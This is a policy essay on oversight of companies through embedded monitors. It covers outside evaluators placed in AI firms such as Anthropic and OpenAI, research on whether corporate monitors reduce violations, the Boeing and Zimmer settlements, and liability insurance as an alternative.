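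The second level requires more non-public information and covers risks across the whole company. The auditors could compare the claim with internal records and ask the engineers about it. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach this level soon.

At the third level, auditors assume still less and examine the full range of relevant systems and procedures. At the fourth, they verify continuously and can rule out any deception serious enough to matter, which would require them to establish for themselves that no unmonitored computers existed. Neither level is feasible yet, so if a law placed evaluators in companies tomorrow, there would be no guarantee that they would catch someone determined to deceive them.

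Depending on the level, auditors might need to interview staff and see a model's internal workings, its training process, how the company divides its computing power and what its managers decided about safety. AI would help with some of this. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its software. They propose using automated tools to monitor the parts that change quickly, and sending people in periodically to study matters that change more slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A major release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review.

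This division of labor supports the case for human evaluators, but Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, both for-profit and nonprofit, because they doubt that governments alone would have the expertise and speed needed. A separate body, whose standards the government approves, would oversee the auditors.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, without waiting for a law, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive that access. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their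 conclusions.

METR's team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive findings. A state evaluator could presumably still give those findings to a regulator.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has too few people, Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and by METR's own account some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges objects in particular to the comparison with banks, where the supervisor comes from the government. The criticism seems right about authority, but METR's access still has some value. Six people with internal tools can learn things that no outsider could, and Anthropic's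 reputation would suffer somewhat if it threw them out.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access on September 12, and the company signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements fall short of employee-level access and that OpenAI appears to be retreating from Altman's pledge. A company can quietly narrow such a promise, but it would need a legislature's agreement to narrow a statute.

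Evaluators have tried to set minimum terms for their work inside companies, but only a law could oblige a company to meet them. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose how much access they had and take no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks companies to host several organizations and let them publish their disagreements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the arrangement may "not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

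### Experts, secrets and speed

Few people know how to evaluate the most advanced models, and a government would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, so governments would also compete with one another for evaluators.

The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private organizations instead, because adequate tests do not exist yet and must be developed fast. This is a fair reason to bring in private researchers, but neither private organizations nor governments can run tests that do not exist. An AI compliance agent would be in a worse position than either, since somebody has to tell it what counts as a violation. A food inspector has a code that lists the colors of rot to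 look for. Until AI has something similar, evaluators will have to work out many of their questions on the job.

However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts only roughly five leading developers and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. A team the size of METR's at each company would come to 30 people. Even if Gyges is right that METR is understaffed and the number needed is several times higher, a government could probably hire that many if it paid well. The ASSURE Act might ease the problem by giving outside experts the state's authority without making them civil servants.

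Understaffing would do real damage. The institute examined a proposal for mandatory federal tests before release, under which a developer could release a model if the government missed its testing deadline. With too few testers, the rule would delay each model and then let it through untested.

Security is a more awkward objection, because each evaluator with an employee's access is another person a foreign government could bribe or a hacker could impersonate. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. The most sensitive material could go to a few members of a team, who would read it on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarize it for them. These measures would reduce the risk but also limit what most evaluators see. An AI agent that releases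 one bit a week still has a clear advantage on security.

How much an evaluation delays a model's release depends on when the evaluators start. An agency that first sees the model just before its release has to delay the release to evaluate it. An evaluator who has followed the training for months could have most of the work done by then. That would not help with a model that changes every night, where automated checks would have to cover the changes between human evaluations.

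Evaluators placed by the state are also exposed to political pressure. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI center, which is supposed to be independent, were informally answering to a White House office. Private evaluators face political pressure too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes attacks on some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk. A statute could set how often state evaluators must test and require them to publish results, which would make it harder for an administration to stop their work, but it could not guarantee that the officials who receive the results would be willing to act on them.

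## The case against relying on embedded monitors

Prosecutors who require a monitor have usually also agreed not to seek a conviction. Some critics think this deal lets companies off too lightly. Others object that it lets prosecutors interfere in management, when a large enough fine or insurance bill would give the company its own reasons to reform. Both groups conclude that the public should not rely on a monitor to keep a company honest.

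### Companies that settle and offend again

In *Soft on Corporate Crime*, Claypool (2019) reviewed the 535 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department had signed since 1992. Claypool works for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants more corporate prosecutions. He found 38 companies that faced another federal criminal case after signing an agreement. They accounted for 78 of the 535 agreements, and 24 of the companies received more than one. Nearly all were very large, and half were banks or other financial firms.

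A company that breaks its agreement is supposed to face the charges it avoided. Claypool found only seven cases in which the department punished a breach. It extended the agreement in four and prosecuted in three. Twelve of the repeat offenders faced a new criminal case before their old agreement had expired, and the department held none of them to account for the apparent breach.

The drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb offended again while it had a monitor. It had signed an agreement in 2005 over securities fraud. In 2007, four days before the agreement ended, it pleaded guilty to lying to the government about a secret deal to keep a generic drug off the market. The US attorney decided this was a breach, but one the company had "cured" by dismissing executives and making internal reforms.

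If each of the other 457 agreements was with a different company, repeat offenders make up about 8 percent of the companies. That is not a general failure, although the figure leaves out any crime that the government missed or chose not to charge. Very large companies also have more employees who might break the law. Most of the agreements did not include a monitor, so the count is better evidence that prosecutors forgive breaches than that monitors fail.

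In *Crime and the Corporation*, the law professor John Coffee (2022) doubts that anyone can rehabilitate a corporation, which is a monitor's purpose. He thinks the trouble starts with the size and target of the penalties, and calls the present system "more carrots than sticks". Even record fines seldom move a company's share price, and companies can often absorb them as a cost of doing business. The fines fall on shareholders, mostly large funds that own thousands of stocks and gain little from watching any one of them. Senior managers could do much more to prevent crime, but Coffee considers them the group the law deters least. He would cut the incentive pay of a convicted company's senior managers as a group, and offer leniency only for conduct that helps deter crime, such as turning in the people responsible.

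### Agreements compared with convictions

Prosecutors turned to these agreements partly because they feared that a conviction could destroy a company. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had collapsed after its prosecution in the Enron scandal, and about 28,000 employees lost their jobs. But Claypool cites research by the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff on 54 public companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. Only five failed, and Markoff attributed none of the failures to the conviction.

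If companies can survive convictions, it matters more whether agreements make them behave better. *Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023) compared US public companies that pleaded guilty with those that signed agreements between 2003 and 2018. The companies that signed agreements were less likely to face another criminal prosecution or an SEC case over their accounts, but more likely to break federal, state and local regulations. Among companies settling financial crimes, those that pleaded guilty were more likely to have weak internal controls afterward.

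These results don't support the claim that agreements are useless, but they are hard to interpret. Prosecutors choose who gets an agreement and tend to favor companies that cooperate, and those companies may have been easier to reform anyway. The same department also decides whether to bring the next case, so if it is as forgiving as Claypool believes, some of the drop in later prosecutions could reflect leniency.

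Agreements may not protect employees and investors either. *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance* (De Franco, Small and Wahid, 2019), a preliminary paper, compared 109 companies that signed agreements with 496 that the government prosecuted. Stock returns were 15.5 percentage points lower at the companies with agreements after one year, and 21.4 points lower after three. Sales growth and staff growth were also each about 11 points lower. These results weaken the case for agreements as a way to spare innocent people, but they also make agreements look less lenient. Some of the slower sales growth might be a good sign, since a device maker that stops bribing hospitals will probably sell fewer devices.

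### When prosecutors should leave management alone

In *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution*, Arlen and Kahan object to the reforms that settlements impose rather than to their leniency. Traditionally, the law punishes a company when its employees commit a crime, and does so more heavily if the company had no effective compliance program, hid the crime or refused to cooperate. The company knows these duties in advance and can decide how best to meet them. Under a settlement, a prosecutor writes new duties for one company after the crime, and can punish it for neglecting them even if nobody offends again. If the device maker promised to review every distributor's contract by June and finished in August, prosecutors could revive the bribery charge even though nobody had paid another bribe.

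Arlen and Kahan would allow such reforms only where managers gained personally from the crime or from weak efforts to catch it. Suppose the device maker's sales director earned a bonus on every sale, including those won with bribes. A bigger fine would fall mainly on shareholders, and the director would still have a reason to ignore the bribes. In that case prosecutors should give specific people precise duties, or hand the policing to someone who doesn't share in the gains, such as an outside director or a monitor.

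A weak compliance program is not enough to justify requiring a company to make reforms. Arlen and Kahan think reforms are probably unnecessary if a controlling shareholder can restrain the managers, if the managers investigated and reported the crime themselves, or if the company has since changed hands. If a company cannot pay its fine, or its business needs special safeguards, they prefer general rules or changes to the ordinary penalties.

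Arlen and Kahan's argument is theoretical, and they would limit monitorships but not rule them out. Like Coffee, they hold that fining shareholders does little to change managers who profit from wrongdoing. Coffee would reduce those managers' pay, while Arlen and Kahan would have someone else do the policing.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

Some recent proposals would have AI companies pay private organizations to check their safety. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a 2026 essay published by the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, objects to letting developers choose and pay these organizations. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead.

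An insurer has a different incentive from an auditor because it pays for its own mistakes. Suppose it covers an AI company for $1 billion in damage and estimates the chance of such a loss at 1 percent a year. It must charge $10 million a year to break even. If the company is careless and the true chance is 3 percent, the insurer loses an average of $20 million a year at that price. An auditor who made the same error would keep the fee. The insurer therefore has reason to inspect the company, charge it more for poor safeguards and refuse cover if the risk is too high.

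Insurance can also make a company less careful, since the insurer will pay for accidents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts outweigh this effect. Trout works for an AI insurance firm, which did not fund the article. His best example is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and sets each plant's premium partly by what the inspectors find.

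Relying on insurers for outside scrutiny is difficult when potential losses are large or unfamiliar. Insurers withdrew affordable terrorism cover after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and would not cover the first nuclear plants until the government intervened. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout reports that a few might cover an AI company for several hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of that sum. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. The largest companies could avoid outside scrutiny by insuring themselves through subsidiaries. An insurer can also reduce its payout by helping a client hide evidence of negligence, which does not prevent any harm.

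Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to buy at least $2 billion of insurance, for catastrophes only, and would forbid them to buy it from their own subsidiaries. The developers could form a jointly owned insurer, or the government could force existing insurers to share the risk. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related plan in which each AI company would pay part of the damage from a rival's catastrophe and so have a reason to watch its rivals. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests bonds whose buyers earn regular payments but can lose their money in a defined disaster. These plans could raise more money than a single insurer would risk. None of them would help much after a disaster so large that nobody could pay for it, and fear of such disasters is one of the main reasons for monitoring AI companies.

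Insurers also need to know what they are insuring, but they cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that several have asked regulators for permission to limit their cover for AI errors. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers will need independent checks on AI companies before they can judge catastrophic risks. If so, compulsory insurance would still require monitors, though it would change whom they work for.

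### Boeing

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement and admitted that it had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the plane's flight-control software. It paid a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to victims' families, according to FlightGlobal. Boeing also promised to run a compliance program to prevent fraud, but the agreement did not require an independent monitor to check that it did.

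In January 2024, days before the agreement's three-year term was due to end, a panel blew out of another 737 Max in flight. In May the Justice Department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement. An attachment to the department's later *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) sets out the reasons. Boeing's mechanics stamp a record when they finish each step, and the company relies on those stamps when it certifies to the FAA that a plane is fit to fly. At a factory in South Carolina, false stamps made the records look complete when the work was not. Boeing had received hundreds of internal reports of improper stamping and responded with training that it never properly tested. Senior executives had also prioritized keeping planes moving through the factories over reducing out-of-order work, which makes defects more likely. The compliance staff took no part in assessing that risk.

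Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024, citing concerns about the monitoring. After the change of administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. The Spokesman-Review notes that a conviction could have threatened Boeing's contracts with the Defense Department and NASA, although those agencies could have waived any restrictions.

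The May 2025 settlement cost Boeing another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety and compliance. It replaced the monitor with a compliance consultant, whom Boeing proposed and the department had to approve. The consultant reports to prosecutors in confidence and must tell them directly about apparent crimes. Boeing can reject any recommendation if it explains why. The consultant may not review the substance of Boeing's engineering or manufacturing decisions, which the agreement leaves to the FAA, even though the breach arose largely in the factories.

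O'Connor reluctantly dismissed the case in November 2025. He wrote that Boeing had failed to reform "on its own" and would now try again with "a consultant of its own choosing" (quoted in The Texas Lawbook). But he said he could not refuse the dismissal because prosecutors had not acted in bad faith (Claims Journal, 2025). An appeals court denied the families' petitions in March 2026. It refused a rehearing in May, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

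Boeing is a strong example for critics who want more punishment, because it broke one agreement, got another and still has no conviction. The case is weak evidence against monitors, because Boeing never had one under either agreement. It also counts against relying on money alone, because the $2.5 billion that Boeing paid in 2021 did not fix the problem. The executives' wish to keep planes moving suggests that managers may have benefited from weak policing. If they did, Boeing is the kind of company for which even Arlen and Kahan would consider a monitor.

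### What an AI monitor would change

An AI compliance agent reading Boeing's South Carolina records would have found a stamp beside every step. It might have caught some of the false stamps, such as when a mechanic stamped 20 steps within a minute. It could also have shown that reports of bad stamping continued after the training, but Boeing already had those reports. Somebody still had to slow the production line, and prosecutors had to be willing to punish the company if nobody did.

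Coffee's and Claypool's objections therefore apply to an AI agent at least as much as to a human monitor, and perhaps more. Because an agent would be cheap, prosecutors could add one to almost any settlement and present it as serious reform, which would make a lenient deal easier to defend.

A jointly agreed agent would avoid much of the complaint about interference, because its task could not grow without the company's consent and it would not argue with managers about strategy. But it would detect every late form and missed deadline. Unless the parties agreed in advance which lapses mattered, prosecutors would have many more chances to punish a company that had committed no new crime. Arlen and Kahan think outside policing is justified where managers gain from weak controls. An agent run by the firm would be least useful there, because those managers could also weaken the agent.

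Insurers might have the most use for an AI compliance agent. It could show them whether a safeguard was really running, and they would lose money if they trusted a bad safeguard. But the agent's logs could also help victims prove negligence in court, so an insurer might prefer not to keep them. Trout proposes stricter liability, under which a company pays for the harm even if no one can prove it was careless.

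Car insurers already use a simple version of this arrangement. Some drivers let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount, and Trout cites a study in which those who did so became 30 percent safer. But these drivers had volunteered, and they were already safer than other drivers. An AI company with something to hide would probably refuse the agent unless the law required it or no insurer would cover the company without it.

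## Whether monitors reduce misconduct

Companies with corporate monitors, unlike drivers who volunteer for an insurer's monitoring, are probably worse than average, because prosecutors send monitors to the companies they trust least. A simple comparison of companies with and without monitors could therefore make monitors look useless even if they worked well.

*Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) dealt with this by following the same companies before, during and after their settlements. It found that companies with monitors committed 18 to 25 percent fewer violations while the monitor was on site, relative to companies that had settled without one. The difference faded after the monitor left. The paper describes this as the first large-sample evidence on the question, and most of what is known about monitors' effect on misconduct still comes from this one study.

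### How the study worked

Gallo and colleagues started with 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department signed with publicly listed companies between 2001 and 2019. Of these, 59 required a monitor, a little under a third. Foreign bribery was the most common offense, accounting for 67 of the agreements and 27 of the monitorships. The average monitorship lasted 31 months, and the monitor typically had to submit three or four reports to the department.

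Prosecutors did not assign monitors at random. Companies that had reported their own misconduct were about 20 percentage points less likely to get one. Going from the lowest penalties to the highest raised the likelihood of a monitor by 33 to 42 points. Companies with more independent directors were less likely to get a monitor, but size, debt and profitability made no clear difference. Politics also mattered, since some administrations favored monitors more than others did. This helps researchers because similar companies sometimes got different treatment for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

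The researchers counted violations using Violation Tracker, a database in which the nonprofit Good Jobs First collects penalties from 47 federal agencies. They included every kind of violation, not just repeats of the original offense. If the device maker settled a bribery case and a regulator later fined one of its factories over unpaid overtime, the fine would count. The count would miss any bribe that nobody discovered.

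From 2000 to 2019, the companies committed 8,820 recorded violations. About 37 percent were employment violations, 25 percent were environmental, and only 2 percent involved foreign bribery. The companies averaged 46 violations each, but the median was 20 because a few had hundreds. The researchers left out Alpha Natural Resources, which had 3,840.

They then compared changes over time in the two groups. Suppose monitored companies averaged ten violations per year before their settlements and nine per year during them, while unmonitored companies went from ten to twelve. If the monitored companies had followed the same trend as the others, they would have reached twelve. The estimated effect of the monitors is therefore three fewer violations per year, or a 25 percent reduction.

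This comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without monitors. Their trends did not differ significantly before the settlements, which makes the assumption reasonable but cannot prove it.

### The size of the effect, and how long it lasts

The fall ranges from 18 to 25 percent across several versions of the analysis, each accounting for a different settlement term, such as a required change to the board. Gallo and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups after the agreements ended, and conclude that companies returned to their earlier levels of misconduct.

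The evidence that violations rose again after monitorships ended is weaker than the evidence that they fell during them. In the simplest version of the analysis, monitored companies had about 23 percent fewer violations during the monitorship and about 9 percent fewer afterward. The margin of error around the second figure runs from roughly 26 percent fewer to 12 percent more, so the data are consistent with either a complete relapse or a modest lasting benefit that the study was too small to detect.

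The researchers translate their percentages into "8 to 12 fewer violations" per company. They seem to get this by taking 18 to 25 percent of the average company's 46 violations, but those are spread over 20 years, and no monitor stayed that long. The average is 2.3 violations a year, or about seven in three years. A three-year monitorship would therefore prevent one or two violations at the average company and fewer than one at the median company.

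### Checks on the comparison

Monitored companies had paid larger penalties and accepted more reforms than unmonitored ones, so something other than the monitor might explain the fall. When the researchers compared companies with similar sizes, penalties, boards and records of self-reporting, they found a fall of 23 to 25 percent. When they instead gave more weight to the unmonitored companies that most resembled the monitored ones, the fall was 25 to 32 percent.

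Their most useful check compared companies with and without monitors whose agreements were otherwise closely matched. Two companies might both have promised to retrain their sales staff and review every distributor, for example, with a monitor overseeing the work at only one of them. To find such matches, the researchers removed the passages about monitors and scored how similar the remaining obligations were. In this comparison the fall was 18 or 19 percent, though the statistical evidence was weaker. This suggests that the monitors added something beyond the promised reforms.

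The companies might still have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how dishonest their sales teams were. The researchers calculated that a hidden difference would have to matter between 2 and 32 times as much as the measured ones to account for the whole effect, depending on the assumptions. That makes a hidden cause less likely, provided the measured differences were important.

Regulators might also inspect a company less often when they know it has a monitor, and recorded violations would then fall even if the company behaved no better. Gallo and colleagues found no statistically significant drop in EPA inspections at monitored companies. But among companies that the EPA inspected at all, the estimated drop was about 23 percent, as large as the fall in violations. That estimate was too imprecise to show whether inspections fell.

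There is good reason to doubt that fewer inspections explain the result, because inspections at those companies were still about 20 percent lower after the monitor left, when violations were rising again. But the EPA is only one of many agencies in the data, and others may have behaved differently.

The researchers acknowledge that their findings may not apply to private companies and that they may have missed other explanations. They did not attempt a full comparison of costs and benefits.

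### What changed inside the companies

To find out how monitors had this effect, Gallo and colleagues looked for changes in how executives talked during earnings calls, in which listed companies discuss their results with financial analysts. They analyzed only the question-and-answer part, which is harder to script than the opening statement.

The researchers started with words such as "ethics" and "compliant", used a computer program to find other words that people use in similar contexts, and checked the list by hand. They scored each company each year by the share of its calls that these words made up, giving more weight to distinctive words. While a monitor was on site, scores rose by 24 to 28 percent relative to those of unmonitored companies. They conclude that monitors reduced violations by improving these norms, and that the norms slipped back once the monitor left.

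The published figures support this conclusion only weakly. The estimated improvement in the scores was slightly larger after the monitor left, but it was less precise and no longer statistically significant. The figure for the effect on violations through norms is also positive, which would mean that better norms led to more violations. The sign may be a misprint, but the figure is very small either way. Analysts probably also ask more questions about compliance when a company has a monitor, so the scores may partly reflect what analysts wanted to discuss.

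Some monitors may have had a more lasting effect than others. The scores remained higher after the monitor left if the monitor had done the job before or stayed longer. Only a quarter of the monitors had done the job before. Nearly three quarters were former prosecutors, but that background made no detectable difference. None of these traits predicted how many violations a company committed, though with so few monitored companies the researchers could easily have missed a real effect.

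Changes to the board seem to have had a more lasting effect on violations. Some agreements required a company to add independent directors, create a new committee or give its board more reports. These companies had about 19 percent fewer violations during the agreement and about 15 percent fewer afterward, although the second figure is less certain. Companies with new accounting controls had 26 percent fewer violations afterward, but most of that difference existed before they signed their agreements.

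If the board results hold up, permanently changing who oversees a company may reduce misconduct more in the long run than appointing a temporary monitor. An AI compliance agent could also be permanent, but it would change what the existing overseers know without replacing them.

### What the companies lost and what investors gained

Monitors' fees are rarely public. Gallo and colleagues estimate from press reports and conversations with lawyers that the average monitorship costs $30 million to $50 million, including the monitor's team, and that one cost $130 million. The average is about 2 percent of a company's net income. If a monitorship prevents one or two violations, preventing each one costs roughly $17 million to $40 million. That would be far too much to spend on preventing a case of unpaid overtime, but it might be worthwhile for a large bribery scheme.

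Companies with monitors also innovated less afterward. The paper reports that they applied for "43 fewer patents", but its estimate works out to about 43 percent fewer, relative to unmonitored companies. The value of their new patents was 56 percent lower, judged by how share prices moved when the government granted the patents. Spending on research had already dropped during the monitorship.

Gallo and colleagues suspect that monitors make executives more cautious, and that executives may later drop their commitment to compliance because it gets in the way of taking risks. The evidence for the loss of innovation is statistically weaker than the evidence for the fall in violations, and companies with worse offenses might have cut back on innovation anyway. But if monitoring itself makes people cautious, replacing a monitor with cheap software would save the fees without preventing the loss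 of innovation, and an agent that was never removed could make that loss permanent.

Investors nevertheless seem to like monitors. *The Spread of Corporate Misconduct* (Marangoni 2021), a doctoral thesis, examines foreign bribery settlements in work done with Igor Goncharov. The estimated return shareholders demanded fell by about 1.8 percentage points at companies that had to take a monitor and rose by 0.9 points at companies that did not. Over the three days around the announcement, share prices rose by about 1.5 percent in the first group and fell by about 1 percent in the second. Banks also charged monitored companies less for loans without imposing stricter terms.

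Marangoni interprets this as a recovery of trust. Shareholders ultimately pay for the monitor, so their reaction suggests they expected the benefits to exceed the cost. But we can't infer from it whether the companies stopped paying bribes. An AI agent might reassure investors just as well without reducing misconduct. Shirley's comparison of agreements with guilty pleas gave mixed results and does not isolate the effect of monitors.

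### Presence or authority

Suppose prosecutors replaced the device maker's monitor with an AI agent that both sides had agreed on, and left it running after the settlement expired. Whether the agent would keep violations down depends on why the monitor kept them down.

Perhaps people behave better when they think someone is watching. This would fit the timing, since violations fell while the monitor was there and rose again later. Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy works, wrote in a summary of an earlier version of the study that it is much easier to keep companies in line under scrutiny than to change them for good. If being watched explains the improvement, an agent might do better than a human monitor, because it would read every payment and never leave, so the company would not need to change for good.

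Or perhaps senior managers were responding to a person with authority. Daily Journal's *The Secret Life of Corporate Monitors* quotes Dan Ray, who served as a monitor twice. Ray toured plants on several continents with a small team of accountants and lawyers, and met everyone from the chairman to the most junior sales staff. Ray says the companies cooperated because they knew they could face a criminal trial if they failed to satisfy the monitor. An executive who would worry about disappointing Ray might leave an automated alert unread.

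The drop in violations hardly changed when Gallo and colleagues left out violations of the type that had led to each settlement. A monitor investigating the device maker's bribes would spend most of the time on distributors and commissions, with little reason to check overtime records or waste pipes. If violations fell in those areas too, managers had probably become more careful in general, perhaps because they feared that any new offense would count against them with prosecutors. An AI agent that read only payments to distributors would give managers much less reason to correct overtime violations.

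Three quarters of the unmonitored companies had to create or improve a compliance program, and prosecutors could charge any company that broke its agreement. The study therefore measured what an outside monitor adds to a company's own compliance work and the threat of prosecution. A firm-run agent would instead improve the company's own compliance work. It might catch more misconduct, but the 18 to 25 percent fall is not evidence that it would.

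A monitorship and the settlement behind it usually end at about the same time, so the threat of prosecution ends when the monitor leaves. The study therefore cannot show what happens when a monitor stays on with no charges pending, as even a jointly agreed agent would if it were permanent. An agent that reported to a regulator with power to impose fines might preserve some of the pressure on the firm.

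Root Martinez argues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that new procedures are not enough when breaking rules is part of a company's culture. At Volkswagen, which had deceived regulators about its diesel cars' emissions, the monitor's job therefore included leadership accountability and internal reporting as well as technical compliance. An AI compliance agent could count the employee complaints that reached the board, but it would find it harder to make directors care about them.

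Authority seems the more likely explanation, although the evidence is thin. If so, an agent could still help by giving a human monitor or regulator better evidence to show the managers. This explanation is mainly a reason to doubt an agent that works alone and whose reports nobody important has to answer.

### Recorded violations and real ones

Violation Tracker contains only violations that an agency discovered and penalized. Suppose the device maker's distributors pay 100 bribes a year and the authorities discover ten. A monitor cuts the number of bribes to 80, the authorities still discover one in ten, and the recorded count falls to eight. Now suppose an AI agent also cuts the number to 80 but exposes half of them. The recorded count rises to 40. By the measure Gallo and colleagues used, the agent would appear to have increased misconduct, even though it prevented as many bribes as the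 monitor and exposed far more.

Human monitors also expose violations. The monitor at Bristol-Myers Squibb uncovered antitrust violations, and the chief executive lost his job. If other monitors did the same, the real improvement at monitored companies may have been larger than the study found. The improvement would have been smaller if employees became better at hiding violations or if agencies treated companies that already had a monitor more leniently.

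Having the monitor do the counting would not solve this. *Monitoring the Monitors*, a study of the auditors who check factories in global supply chains, argues that auditors' findings depend on more than the factory's conduct. An AI agent might be more consistent than a team of auditors, but a new model or a revised instruction could double the number of flags it raises overnight, even if the company's conduct stayed the same.

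### A trial that would settle it

A regulator could test the two explanations by randomly assigning companies that had recently broken the same rules to four groups. The first would get no extra monitoring. In the second, an AI agent would check agreed records and send the results to the company and the regulator, but no official would follow up in person. In the third, an official would meet senior managers every month and could ask for documents and explanations, but there would be no agent. The fourth would get both the agent and the official.

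If companies improve because they are being watched, those with only an agent should improve about as much as those with an official. If the improvement depends on the monitor's authority, the agent-only companies should look much like those with no extra monitoring. The fourth group, which has both an official and an agent, might do best, which would suggest that officials achieve more when software supplies the evidence.

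To avoid the problem of detection, separate auditors would examine the same number of randomly chosen transactions at every company without knowing which group it was in. They should include transactions the agent cannot read, such as cash expenses, in case employees moved their misconduct there. After three years, the regulator would withdraw the agent and the official from a random half of the companies and keep auditing all of them for at least two more years. That would show whether the benefit lasts after monitoring ends and whether it lasts if monitoring continues.

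The lottery would have to assign whole companies, because senior managers would respond to an official even if the official visited only some of their offices. The trial would therefore need many companies. Suppose the auditors would normally find about seven violations per company, and monitoring cut this by a fifth. If companies differed only by chance, the trial would need about 50 in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Real companies vary far more than that, so it might need several hundred.

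The Justice Department could not find enough firms for a randomized trial, having imposed only 59 monitors on listed companies in the 19 years that Gallo and colleagues studied. A regulator that supervises thousands of smaller firms could, though it would have to make participation compulsory. Researchers have already run a randomized experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Results from smaller firms would be an imperfect guide to how a multinational behaves when its board fears prosecution.

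## Who chooses and pays the monitor

A monitor can lose independence before the work starts, because the monitor has reason to please whoever controls the appointment and the fee. People usually worry that this will be the company, but in the case that prompted the Justice Department to write its first rules on monitors, they worried that it was the prosecutor.

### Zimmer and John Ashcroft

In September 2007 Zimmer, which makes artificial hips and knees, signed a deferred prosecution agreement with Christopher Christie, the US attorney for New Jersey. Prosecutors had accused Zimmer and its main competitors of using consulting contracts to reward surgeons for choosing their products. The agreement let Christie's office select the monitor after consulting the company. Christie chose former Attorney General John Ashcroft, who had once been his boss, as POGO's *DOJ Documents Shed Light on Deferred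 Prosecution Agreements and Corporate Monitors* points out.

Zimmer was to pay Ashcroft between $28 million and $52 million over 18 months, according to *DOJ Establishes Guidelines for Corporate Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008). For Ashcroft's team of about 30, that is roughly $52,000 to $96,000 per person per month. *Christie and Ashcroft* (Orthopedics This Week) reports that Zimmer said it was "shocked" by the proposed fee. Christie replied that Ashcroft's team had brought him "serious revelations" about the company that needed to be resolved quickly.

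Zimmer was in a poor position to refuse. About two thirds of hip and knee replacements were for patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, and a conviction could have excluded the company from the program.

Ashcroft, in *Testimony of The Honorable John Ashcroft*, told Congress that the company paid all of a monitor's fees, and that spending no taxpayer money "helps insulate a monitor from political pressure". But this arrangement also removed the usual limit on the price, because Christie, the prosecutor who chose Ashcroft, was spending someone else's money, and the company that had to pay could hardly argue. This gave people good reason to distrust how Ashcroft got the job, though it doesn't show that he did it badly.

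Prosecutors had no common rules to follow at the time. Corporate Counsel (2007) analyzed the 28 agreements with monitors that the department signed between 1994 and August 2007 and found that terms could vary greatly from one US attorney to another.

### The selection rules of 2008

*Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (Morford, 2008) stopped US attorneys from choosing, accepting or vetoing a monitor alone. A committee that includes an ethics adviser and at least two senior or experienced prosecutors considers the candidates, and the Deputy Attorney General's office must approve its choice.

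The pool should include at least three qualified candidates where practicable. Either the company picks one and submits the choice to the government, or the government names at least three and the company picks from those. The government should reject anyone whose ties to the company would make a reasonable person doubt their impartiality. The company must promise not to employ the monitor for at least a year after the monitorship ends, since a monitor who hoped for a job there might be slow to report new misconduct.

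Most of these rules would have made it harder to appoint Ashcroft, but the specific check on relationships covers only the monitor's ties to the company. For the monitor's ties to prosecutors, Morford relied on the committee, higher-level approval and the government's general ethics rules. Higher-level approval is weaker protection when the candidate used to run the whole department. Morford also set no limit on fees, though he hoped a narrower task would keep them down.

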